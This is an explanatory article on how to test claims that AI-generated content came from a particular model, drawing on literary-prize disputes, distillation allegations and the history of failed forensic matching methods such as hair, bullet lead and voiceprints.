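# How to validate claims that AI-generated content comes from a particular model

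## What it means to attribute content to an AI model

Attribution means working out which AI model produced a given text, image or recording, while detection means deciding whether AI produced it at all. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) makes this distinction for text, and *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) makes it for images. Prize juries, companies and governments have acted on both kinds of claim, and a wrong one can deprive a writer of an award or put a firm under suspicion of theft. Validating a claim means testing the method behind it on content of known origin, under conditions like those of the dispute, and counting how often the method errs.

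In October 2026 the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing for his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged almost the whole story as AI-generated. The only exception was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). Kundizeza denied using AI. The prize's organisers then spent a month conducting interviews and examining drafts and document timestamps. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that they established he had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours, and that they let the award stand.

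### Four claims about one story

Pangram classifies texts as human, mixed or AI, so its result could support only the broadest claim, that AI wrote the story. An accuser could have claimed more specifically that one of eight well-known models wrote it, that one particular model, M, wrote it and no other did, or that it came from a model whose developer had trained it on M's output (a practice called distillation). Evidence that settles one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

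To support the claim that an AI wrote a text, evidence has to separate machine text from human text, and current tools do this well on benchmarks. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) compared trained detectors with general-purpose models on 36,427 documents. Pangram 4.1, a trained detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, each caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Pangram flagged none as AI-generated and Gemini flagged one.

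The trouble lies more in what the claim means. In one of the benchmarks, a human text counts as AI prose after an edit that changes a median of 2% of its words, while Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above some threshold of editing. The same vagueness turned up in May 2026, when suspicion fell on Jamir Nazir's winning story for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Rausing (2026), the publisher of the literary magazine *Granta*, reported that the magazine had put the question to Claude, the AI model of the US company Anthropic. The answer was that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but it also allowed for a human core that AI had elaborated. A jury might well disqualify a story that a machine wrote and forgive one that a machine polished. (The Commonwealth Foundation's own review later found the allegations unfounded.)

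A closed-set claim, such as "one of these eight models wrote it", assumes that the true source is on a fixed list of candidates. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 799 prompts from eight models, each from a different family, and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Its accuracy was 81%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Accuracy was still 56% after another model had fully paraphrased the answers and the researchers had trimmed them and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation.

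That is a real signal, but a classifier of this kind always names one of its eight models, even when the text is a story by Chekhov. Its answer is useful only if separate evidence shows that the source is one of the eight, such as company records showing that staff had access to those models and no others.

Claiming that M and no other model wrote the text requires open-set attribution, which must be able to return "none of these" because the source may not be among the candidate models. The method must also tell M from its close relatives, which is much harder than telling model families apart. When Modarres and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to distinguish the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

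Desai and colleagues gave their detectors no candidate list at all. They generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 developers and asked five leading models to name the writer of each text. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, scored as follows:

| What the detector had to name | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Developer, for texts by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI models | 99.8% |
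| Developer, for all texts | 59.9% |
| Model family, for all texts | 41.0% |
| Exact model, for all texts | 10.7% |

For texts by models released in 2026, it named the exact model once in 1,792 tries. The 99.8% figure measures something else, so it doesn't support a claim about one exact current model. A classifier trained on samples from the candidate models can do better. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) cites one that distinguished computer programs written by GPT-4.1 from those written by GPT-4o with more than 97% accuracy. That figure applies to code from those two models and should not be assumed to hold for short stories.

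The claim about distillation differs because it concerns what a developer did, not only where a text came from. Style can provide some evidence of distillation. Three of the detectors in the Desai study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Yet one detector, Fable 5.2, had correctly attributed 93% and 77% of the texts by the two previous Kimi releases to Moonshot. Detectors may attribute texts from unfamiliar models to a familiar one, and Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the cases where open models' texts were attributed to Claude. They consider Kimi K3 an exception because the detectors also cited specific Claude traits, such as dry wit, far more often in its texts than in earlier Kimi texts. They call the pattern consistent with distillation, but the evidence supports little more than that, because a model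 could also pick up Claude's style from the many web pages that Claude helped write.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, to Moonshot because metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. If the logs are as described, they are far better evidence of copying than any resemblance in prose. However, outsiders cannot inspect them, and they show that outputs were collected, not that a particular later model was trained on them.

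The difference mattered in July 2026, when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The two-week gap is a good objection to the claim that Fable 5 was the teacher, but it doesn't count against an earlier Claude model, so accusers have to say which model they mean. A later advisory from three US agencies lists the models that each firm targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

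### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can link content to a model. A fingerprint is an unintended regularity in a model's output, such as a frequently repeated phrase or punctuation pattern, that helps identify the model. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the developer adds when the model generates the content. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. The developer's logs of prompts and outputs can show that a model produced the exact text on a certain day for a certain account.

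Most public accusations rest on fingerprints because, unlike watermarks, signatures and logs, they need no advance preparation. But *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that inferring a text's source after the fact, by comparing it with samples from candidate sources, generally yields a probability rather than a cryptographic guarantee. Anyone who relies on such an inference therefore has to know the method's error rate.

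### Error rates, base rates and the likelihood ratio

Suppose a writing competition receives 10,000 entries, of which model M wrote 100, and the organisers check each entry with a method that either attributes it to M or does not.

| | Entries by M | Entries by other sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method names M | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Method does not name M | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

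The **false positive rate** is the share of content *not* from the named source that the method wrongly assigns to it, here 198 of 9,900 items, or 2%. The **false negative rate** is the share of content from the named source that the method misses, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The **base rate** is the share of all the items examined that come from the named source, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

The **likelihood ratio** is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a stated alternative is true. The evidence here is that the method named M. This happens to 90% of M's entries and to 2% of the others, so

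$$\text{LR} = \frac{0.90}{0.02} = 45.$$

This result is 45 times as likely for an entry by M as for an entry from another source. How likely it is that M wrote the entry also depends on how rare M's entries were to begin with, so the result alone does not make M 45 times as likely as another source to have written it.

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which here is 90 plus 9,702 out of 10,000, or 97.9%. Only 90 of the 288 accused entries, or 31%, are M's work, but an organiser who hears "98% accurate" will probably conclude that an accused entry is 98% likely to be. A method that never named M would identify none of M's entries, yet its accuracy would be higher, at 99%.

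Now let M write half of the entries and leave the method alone. It names M correctly 4,500 times and wrongly 100 times. Accuracy *falls* to 94%, yet 98% of the accusations are now right. Neither error rate has moved, and the likelihood ratio is still 45. Only the mix of entries has changed. (Bayes' theorem is the general rule for combining a likelihood ratio with a base rate.)

So the accuracy figure doesn't help anyone make a decision. An organiser who wants to know how much machine writing goes undetected needs the false negative rate, and an honest entrant who fears a false accusation needs the false positive rate. A judge deciding a single case needs the probability that the accusation is true, which she can calculate from the likelihood ratio and the base rate.

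The likelihood ratio also depends on which sources are included in the "other sources" column. The sources that the content could have come from if the claim is false are called the relevant population, and changing this population can greatly reduce the ratio. For example, three detectors confused Kimi K3 with Claude. Even if one of them recognised every genuine Claude text, it would also return the verdict "Claude wrote this" for at least 89% of Kimi K3's texts, so the likelihood ratio for Claude against Kimi K3 cannot exceed 1/0.89, or about 1.1. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side. By contrast, Gemini 4 Carbon's counts give a ratio in the thousands for "AI wrote this" against "a person wrote this", although the exact figure is uncertain because there was only one error among the human texts.

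### A lead and an accusation

The competition's method would work well as a screening tool. It narrows 10,000 entries to 288 and keeps 90 of the 100 it is meant to find. If the organisers then ask the 288 entrants for drafts, the 198 innocent ones lose an afternoon. This use of the result is investigative, because the organisers use it to choose which entries to examine and rely on other evidence to decide each case. If they disqualify all 288 entrants or publish their names, they are using the result as evidence, and more than two thirds of the people they penalise or expose are innocent.

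The two uses require very different amounts of testing. A few hundred texts are enough to show that a false positive rate is near 2%. But for 99% of the accusations to be right at that base rate, the method would have to produce less than one false positive among the 9,900 other entries. To demonstrate a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, a tester would have to run more than 30,000 texts of known origin through the method without an error. Even the unusually large test set in the Desai study, with 9,687 human documents, is too small for that.

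*The Atlantic* offered something like a validation when it told NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous Caine Prize winners as fully human. This was a sensible check because the stories were in the right genre and most were written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so humans almost certainly wrote them. The result makes it very unlikely that Pangram wrongly flags one such story in five, but a detector that wrongly flags one in fifty would still pass the same check about 60% of the time. This evidence was a good reason to ask Kundizeza for his drafts, but weak support for publishing under the headline "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". The organisers looked at his drafts and timestamps, which are evidence of how this particular story was written. No score computed from the finished text can establish that.

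An average error rate can also hide higher error rates for some groups. Mikros describes a 2023 study of seven detectors in which one flagged nearly 98% of a set of English essays by Chinese students as AI-generated, while the detectors rarely misjudged native speakers. NPR notes that most studies of Pangram, a later product, have found no false positives of this kind. Mikros advises against relying on a detector alone when the stakes are high, and wants error rates reported for each linguistic group. Courts also have their own admissibility tests.

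### How far the comparison with forensic science holds

Forensic scientists have faced this sort of problem for over a century. An examiner compares a trace, such as a fingermark or a recorded voice, with a suspected source, but other people might have left the trace instead. Mikros places authorship analysis among these pattern-comparison sciences. Authorship analysis assumes that each person has a distinctive way of using language, an idiolect, whose features recur steadily enough across texts to permit comparison. Attribution to a model has the same structure, with the disputed text as the trace and M as the suspected source. In both cases, a close resemblance means little until someone has checked how many other possible sources resemble the trace just as closely.

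One advantage of examining a model rather than a human suspect is the number of writing samples available. The examiner can have M write a thousand stories to the same brief, for as long as its developer keeps it available, and no person will supply that many.

The comparison is weakest on stability. A person's fingerprints stay the same for life, and their writing style usually changes over years, but developers replace models within months. The replacement may resemble a competitor's product more than its own predecessor, as Kimi K3 did. Knowledge of how particular models write goes out of date just as quickly. Claude Opus 5.5, another of the detectors that Desai and colleagues tested, named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. Mikros therefore recommends that examiners tie each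 claim to a particular version of a model and keep updating their benchmarks.

Unlike people, models can be copied. Anyone can download a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are openly published and run it on a private machine. Identical copies with the same settings produce text with the same statistical properties, so the text alone cannot show whose copy wrote it. If someone trains a copy further, its output may drift from the original's. Modarres and colleagues could tell such adapted versions of one base model apart. Before testifying that a particular model wrote a text, an examiner has to decide whether an altered copy still counts as that model.

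## How earlier forensic matching methods failed

For much of the twentieth century, forensic examiners told US juries that a hair, a bite mark or a bullet matched a suspect, though nobody had measured how often such matches were wrong. DNA analysis had a similar problem at first. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama by his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), recounts that people hailed DNA evidence as infallible in the late 1980s, when laboratories had no validated rules for declaring a match or for working out how often one would arise by chance. After a New York court excluded such evidence in 1989, scientists developed reliable procedures. DNA tests then exposed the problem with other methods. By 2016 they had exonerated 342 defendants in old cases, and in many of those cases an expert had overstated what another kind of match meant.

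In a 2009 review ordered by Congress, the US National Research Council concluded that much forensic evidence, including bite marks and firearm identifications, was introduced in criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation". These methods failed in different ways.

### Overstated testimony: hair

A hair examiner compares a hair from a crime scene with a suspect's hair under a microscope. Different people's hairs can look alike, so the examiner can say at most that the suspect might be the source. In 2002 the FBI used DNA to recheck 170 samples from its own past cases. Its examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of them, but in 9 of those 80 (11%), the hairs came from different people.

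That 11% is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate. A committee of hair specialists later acknowledged that nobody knew the error rate, but denied that this made the discipline less scientific. PCAST (2017), an addendum to the first report, replied that the missing error rate was the central issue.

In court, FBI hair examiners had gone well beyond saying that a person might be the source of a hair. After DNA exonerated three men whom such testimony had helped convict, the bureau agreed to review its examiners' testimony with defence lawyers and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. The Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) gives the first results. The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases and reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner had testified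 against a defendant at trial, and in 257 of those (96%) the testimony contained errors. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. Courts had sentenced at least 35 of the defendants to death, 33 of them after flawed testimony, and states had already executed nine.

Wisconsin Watch (2017), a news organisation, describes the errors: some examiners stated or implied that a hair could only have come from one person, and others attached a statistical weight to the match. The reviewers checked the examiners' statements rather than the hairs, so we can't tell from the 96% figure how many matches were false, and some of the defendants probably did leave the hair.

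### Uniqueness without population data: bite marks

Forensic dentists have compared bitemarks on victims' skin with suspects' teeth on the assumption that everyone's teeth are different. Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues reviewed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Bitemark Analysis* (2023). They concluded in the draft, which changed only slightly in the final version, that the data did not support what NIST called the field's three "key premises": that each person's teeth are unique, that skin records this uniqueness accurately, and that examiners can capture and interpret the identifying features.

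The second and third premises matter more than the first. Even if no two people have identical teeth, many people might leave marks that an examiner cannot tell apart in bruised, stretched skin. Finding out how many would take a large sample of teeth and the marks they make. In the few studies that PCAST found, false positive rates were typically above 10%, and examiners could not agree on whether an injury was a human bite mark.

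Forensic dentists objected to NIST's review. *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video*, hosted by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, complains of misused terminology and broad generalisation, and says that NIST should have invited dental experts with a range of views. Forensic dentists did attend a 2019 meeting that informed the review, according to CSAFE, the statistics centre that ran the meeting. Even if the complaint about consultation is fair, different advisers could not have supplied the missing data, because nobody had collected it.

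### The wrong reference population: bullet lead

When police had no gun, or a bullet was too mangled to show marks from a barrel, the FBI compared the chemistry of its lead with that of bullets from the suspect's ammunition. An examiner took three samples from each bullet and measured seven elements, including antimony, copper and arsenic. If two bullets' ranges overlapped for all seven, the examiner would testify that they probably came from the same "source". The FBI did this in about 2,500 cases between the early 1980s and 2004.

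The FBI's measurements of bullet lead were excellent, and the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004), a study the FBI had requested, called its instruments the best available for the purpose. The inference from matching lead to a suspect failed because the committee could not say what a "source" was. Manufacturers make bullets from large volumes of molten lead, and one uniform volume can yield from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets. A single box of ammunition can also contain bullets of as many as 14 distinct compositions. Bullets from boxes that different people bought may therefore match, and two bullets from the same box may differ.

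The FBI put the probability of a false match at 1 in 2,500. US manufacturers were making about 9 billion bullets a year, so at that rate about 3.6 million bullets from a single year's production would match a given crime-scene bullet by coincidence.

Even that calculation uses the wrong population. If the suspect is innocent, someone else fired the bullet, probably with ammunition from a nearby shop. Suppose a quarter of the cartridges on sale in a town come from the same melt as the suspect's. A match is then certain if the bullet was the suspect's and has a probability of at least 0.25 if it was another local buyer's, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 4, however accurate the chemical analysis is. The committee looked for data on where manufacturers sent their bullets, but it either did not exist or was a trade secret. The committee advised experts not to state any probability that a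 crime-scene bullet came from the defendant.

The FBI suspended the test, studied the committee's recommendations for 14 months, and then abandoned the test in 2005. The FBI (2007) said the main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could evaluate what a match meant.

### Seeing what the suspect's print suggests: the Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and an FBI search of a database of millions of prints returned 20 candidates. An FBI examiner decided that one of them, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, had left the print. Two colleagues agreed, and later so did an independent expert appointed by a court. Mayfield had been in custody for two weeks when Spanish police told the FBI, on the same day the expert reported, that the print belonged to an Algerian,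 Ouhnane Daoud.

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported in 2006 that the two men's prints were unusually similar, with ten points where ridges ended or split in much the same arrangement. The search had made such a coincidence more likely, because the program looks for the closest prints on file, and Daoud's weren't on file. By 2011 the FBI's criminal file covered 67 million people, so a resemblance that occurs in one person in ten million should turn up in it six or seven times.

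After finding the ten points, the examiners reasoned backwards from Mayfield's print and began to "find" further details in the blurred crime-scene print that were visible only in his. They also explained away differences, attributing the mismatch in the whole upper left part of the print to a second touch, perhaps by another person.

Many accounts cite the case as an example of contextual bias, in which irrelevant facts about a case sway an examiner. The investigators concluded that such facts probably contributed to the FBI laboratory's failure to reconsider the match, but they found no evidence that the pressure of a terrorism case caused the original error. The examiners did not know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they identified him. By April 13, when the Spanish police reported that his prints did not match, the laboratory knew his religion and knew that he had represented a convicted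 terrorist. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from television advertising.

FBI examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they see any suspect's prints, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The rule guards against examiners finding features in the crime-scene print because they have seen them in the suspect's, but it does not reduce the chance that two people's prints closely match by coincidence.

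### Leaving out the "inconclusive" answers: firearms

Firearms examiners compare the marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. They may answer "identification", "elimination" or "inconclusive", and the error rate depends heavily on how inconclusive answers are counted.

The best study that PCAST could find was one that the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, carried out in 2014. Examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from *different* guns. They correctly eliminated 1,421, wrongly declared 22 to be matches, and called 735 inconclusive. Three false positive rates are possible:

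| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Include them as acceptable answers | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

PCAST used the first figure and reported a rate of 1 in 66, though given the size of the study, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 46. The third figure is too harsh for most purposes, since an examiner who answers "inconclusive" accuses nobody. But the first two rest on the assumption that examiners are as ready to say "inconclusive" in real cases as they are in a test. If they had felt obliged to decide those 735 comparisons and had wrongly declared a match in a tenth of them, there would have been about 96 false positives, or 4.4% of the total.

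An inconclusive answer can also be evidence against a match. In this study, examiners said "inconclusive" in 11 of 1,090 comparisons (1%) when the cartridge cases came from the same gun and in 34% when they came from different guns, so the answer was about 33 times as likely when the guns were different. A jury that took "inconclusive" as neutral, or as "probably, but we can't be sure", would misread it.

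Many older firearms studies had a worse defect because they were closed-set tests, which an examiner could pass by picking the closest of the candidate guns. PCAST calculated that such tests underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold.

### The rise and fall of voiceprints

Voice identification had already faced both of these difficulties. *Voiceprint Identification*, published in *Nature* in 1962 by Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, reported that people with brief training could match spectrograms of the same speaker by eye more than 99% of the time. A spectrogram is a graph of the sound energy at each frequency over time, and Kersta's term "voiceprint" invited comparison with fingerprints. Police forces adopted the method, and examiners began testifying in criminal trials.

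Kersta's tests were easy, however, because the true speaker was always among the candidates and the recordings came from the same session. In 1972, Oscar Tosi and colleagues at Michigan State University published a much larger experiment, with 250 speakers, 29 examiners and 34,996 trials. They confirmed Kersta's results under conditions like his. But when the recordings came from different sessions and the true speaker might be absent, examiners made false identifications in about 6% of trials and false eliminations in about 13%.

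Tosi's team made the examiners decide in every trial and asked how sure they were. The researchers estimated that examiners free to give no opinion when in doubt would have answered 74% of the trials, with error rates of about 2% and 5%. Supporters could cite these lower rates, but the speakers were all male students at one university, and nobody knew whether an examiner with a noisy telephone recording of an angry caller would recognise which cases to decline.

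The FBI asked the National Research Council to evaluate voiceprint identification. In its 1979 report, *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification*, the council's committee concluded that the technical uncertainties called for great caution in forensic use. The available error rates covered only a few of the many combinations of conditions that arise in real cases. The committee did not call for a ban, but it wanted experts who used the method to explain its limits to the court. The FBI kept using voiceprints for investigative leads but did not offer them as testimony, and the method gradually lost its standing. Modern voice comparison relies mainly on software and likelihood ratios.

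### An error rate that went out of date: camera sensors

A newer failure involves a method for matching photographs to cameras that researchers had tested well. Tiny manufacturing flaws make each pixel in a camera's sensor read slightly too bright or too dark. An analyst can estimate this pattern by removing the visible content from a few dozen of the camera's photographs and combining the remaining noise, then measure how strongly the noise in a disputed photograph correlates with the pattern. By convention, a score above 60 counts as a match, and on older devices fewer than one in a thousand wrong pairings scored that high. Police forces around the world use the method, including in investigations of child sexual abuse.

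In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness*, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020) tested the same threshold on newer devices. They collected more than 33,000 Flickr photographs taken with 372 phones and 114 cameras, and compared each device's pattern with photographs from other devices of the same model. For many phone models the false positive rate was above 5%, at least fifty times the rate examiners had assumed. The researchers suspected that the cause was image processing rather than less distinctive sensors. Phones now process images heavily before saving them, which could leave patterns that many phones share.

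A reply came in October 2026. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, took 1,200 photographs from 30 recent phones and compared only phones of the same model running the same software. They confirmed that a fixed threshold fails. On the iPhone 17 Pro Max, scores for the right phone and for wrong phones were very similar. They traced the problem to a component that all phones of one model share, and corrected for it with a method from speaker recognition. If $s(A)$ is a photograph's score against the suspect's phone, and $s(B_1), \dots, s(B_K)$ are its scores against $K$ other phones of the same model and software version, the corrected score is

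$$\Delta = s(A) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s(B_i).$$

A photograph that scores 90 against the suspect's phone easily passes the old threshold. If it scores 85 on average against other phones of the same model, its corrected score is only 5.

The correction made attribution more accurate, especially for Apple phones, which suggests that the individual signal is still present. The correction is not ready for court, because some groups in the experiment had only 40 wrong pairings, and Loison and colleagues compared methods at a false positive rate of 5%, which they call too high for forensic work. The corrected score also changes with the choice of comparison phones, so an examiner needs access to a suitable set.

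### The test PCAST set, and the objections

PCAST divided validating a method into two stages. The first, *foundational validity*, means that tests have shown the method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. If the method depends on human judgement, the only adequate evidence is "black-box" studies, in which many examiners judge samples of known origin and researchers count the errors. More than one group must run such studies.

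*Validity as applied* concerns the case at hand. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, and must have used it reliably in this case. They must report the method's error rates, show that the samples in the validation studies resemble the evidence in the case, and claim no more than the studies support. A method can pass the first stage and fail the second, for example when a fingerprint examiner applies it to a smudge much less clear than any print in the studies.

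PCAST's verdicts were as follows. The fractions for fingerprints and firearms are upper 95% confidence bounds on the false positive rate.

| Method | Foundational validity in 2016 | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person or a simple mixture | Established | Chance matches extremely rare; laboratory mistakes commoner |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Established for some software, within narrow limits | Little testing with more than three people |
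| Fingerprints | Established | 1 in 306 in one study, 1 in 18 in another |
| Firearms | Not yet: only one suitable study | 1 in 46 |
| Bite marks | Far from established | Typically above 10% |
| Shoeprints, matched to one particular shoe | No suitable studies | Unknown |
| Hair | No suitable studies | 11% of declared matches wrong |

Prosecutors and examiners objected strongly to PCAST's report. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to dispute its logic. The Justice Department said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet PCAST's criteria. PCAST then invited submissions and received 26 responses citing more than 400 papers, but found nothing that changed its conclusions. In December 2016 the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer.

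Others argued that experience, training and professional standards could also establish validity. One committee compared forensic examiners with doctors, who often rely on judgement when trials are lacking. PCAST replied that a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, whereas the law requires an expert witness to use reliable methods. Casework also gives examiners little of the feedback that would improve their judgement, because even a hair examiner with thirty years of experience has rarely learned which of their matches were wrong.

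Fingerprint specialists raised a better objection, that rushing to run black-box studies could take money away from developing objective, computer-based methods. PCAST largely agreed for methods that had already passed such tests, such as fingerprint analysis. It said that examiners in a discipline with an untested method could stop testifying and develop an objective replacement instead.

Later work has partly vindicated the firearms examiners. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023), the second large study that PCAST had wanted, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. Their estimated false positive rates were 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. But those rates include inconclusive answers in the total, and examiners gave that answer for about two thirds of the bullets from different guns. Among the conclusive answers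 for those bullets, about 2% were false matches, so the dispute over inconclusive answers remains open.

### Which failures could recur with AI fingerprints

Most of these failures can happen without a human examiner, so AI attribution could repeat them. The closest parallel is bullet lead analysis. One model, like one melt of lead, can supply millions of people, so linking a text to the model doesn't link it to a particular user. Related models can also share quirks because they share training data or a common ancestor, much as phones of the same make and model share image processing. A false positive rate from tests against unrelated models would be far too low for a dispute between two closely related ones, and it might not hold after the next release.

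In tests, a closed-set classifier of AI text has the same advantage as a firearms examiner who knows that the right gun is among the candidates. Investigators who search hundreds of models for the closest match to a disputed text also risk repeating the FBI's error in the Mayfield case, because the search will always return a closest match, even if the true source is missing. And a detector can have a very low error rate if it gives no result for short or heavily edited texts, but that rate is of little use to a teacher if most student essays are short or heavily edited.

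Automated methods avoid some of these problems. If a fixed program receives only the disputed text, its result cannot be influenced by the suspect's religion or by a colleague's earlier declaration of a match. With the same version and settings, it can give the same answer every time. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications, so the average error rate was a poor guide to any one witness's accuracy, whereas every copy of a program performs alike. A tester can also run a program on 100,000 texts, more than any panel of examiners could read.

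These advantages shrink when the detector is a general-purpose chatbot. If someone asks it whether a prizewinning story is AI-generated and mentions that readers have already accused the author, they have given it the kind of information that laboratories try to keep from examiners. People also choose which detector to run, where to set its threshold and whether to try another when the first finds nothing.

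Forensic software needs empirical testing even when its mathematics is sound. In a murder case in New York State, two competing programs gave different answers on whether a DNA sample contained a trace, of around 1%, from the defendant. When PCAST met the developers, one of them argued that his software needed no empirical testing because its likelihood-ratio method made it mathematically impossible to implicate the wrong person. PCAST said that the mathematics was sound, but that the program also relied on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, and only tests on samples of known origin could show whether those assumptions were right.

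## Traces in the content that distinguish one model from another

Different AI models answer the same question with different length, layout and vocabulary. Each model's habits recur across its answers, so software can be trained on samples to detect them in a disputed text. AI-generated images carry comparable traces in their fine detail. Under good conditions these traces identify a model very accurately, but they quickly become less reliable when the candidate models are closely related or when someone has edited, compressed or cropped the content.

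### How a classifier learns to recognise a model's text

The study of eight model families by Modarres and colleagues shows the usual procedure. It begins with text of known origin. The researchers gave every model the same 799 prompts, so the topic of an answer could not reveal its source. They then turned each answer into numbers of four kinds:

- Layout: 25 measurements, such as the number of words, paragraphs, headings, bullet points and commas.
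- Grammar and vocabulary: 17 measurements, such as average word length and the share of function words like "the" and "of", plus the frequencies of short sequences of parts of speech.
- Wording: the frequencies of single words, word pairs and strings of three to five characters, with less weight for those that occur in most texts.
- Meaning: an embedding, which is a list of 1,536 numbers, computed by a separate AI model, that places texts with similar content close together.

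The classifier itself was a logistic regression. It gives each feature a weight for each candidate model, adds up the weighted features and converts the totals into probabilities. If $x$ is the list of features, $w_k$ the weights for model $k$ and $b_k$ a constant, then

$$P(\text{model } k \mid x) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{8} e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights until the true sources of the training answers tend to get high probabilities. For example, if one model rarely uses headings, each heading in a text lowers that model's score.

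The researchers divided the prompts into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. They kept all answers to a prompt, and any paraphrases of those answers, in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a variant of a text it had trained on.

### Which cues survive editing

Modarres and colleagues repeated the test on altered versions of the answers. In the "stripped" version, they cut up to 15 words from each end and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. In the paraphrased version, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each answer in full. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

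| Evidence used | Raw | Stripped | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 52.4% | 25.6% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 60.7% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Wording | 80.1% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Meaning | 66.0% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All four combined | 81.4% | 67.0% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Wording alone identifies the model nearly as well as all the clues combined. Layout is a strong clue in a raw chatbot answer, but it is the easiest to lose, since pasting text into an essay or an email can remove most of it. Length matters too. The classifier was right about 22% of the time when given only the first 50 words of a paraphrased and stripped answer, and about 27% of the time when given only the last 50.

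The kind of task made an even bigger difference. When the researchers trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth, it was right for 95% of answers that gave arguments or advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. It was right for only 36% of answers that rewrote a passage supplied in the prompt and 39% of those that combined supplied notes. In these tasks, the supplied text determines more of the answer. Polishing a student's draft is a similar task for a chatbot, so the 81% figure would be badly misleading there.

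Classifiers also tend to do poorly on languages they weren't trained on. A classifier trained on answers in English, Chinese or Persian and tested on one of the other two was right only 20% to 39% of the time, even on raw text. (These tests left out the wording features, which depend on the script.) *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (La Cava, Macko and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on news articles in 18 languages, written by people or by seven older models. The best methods scored 0.93 out of 1, but only after training on all 18 languages. Methods trained on a few languages did poorly on other language families and scripts.

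### What the accuracy is worth as evidence

A classifier with 81.4% accuracy among eight models provides fairly strong evidence. If its errors are spread evenly over the seven wrong answers, it attributes to model A 81.4% of A's texts and about 2.7% of each other model's texts, a likelihood ratio of about 31. For paraphrased and stripped text, the ratio is about 9.

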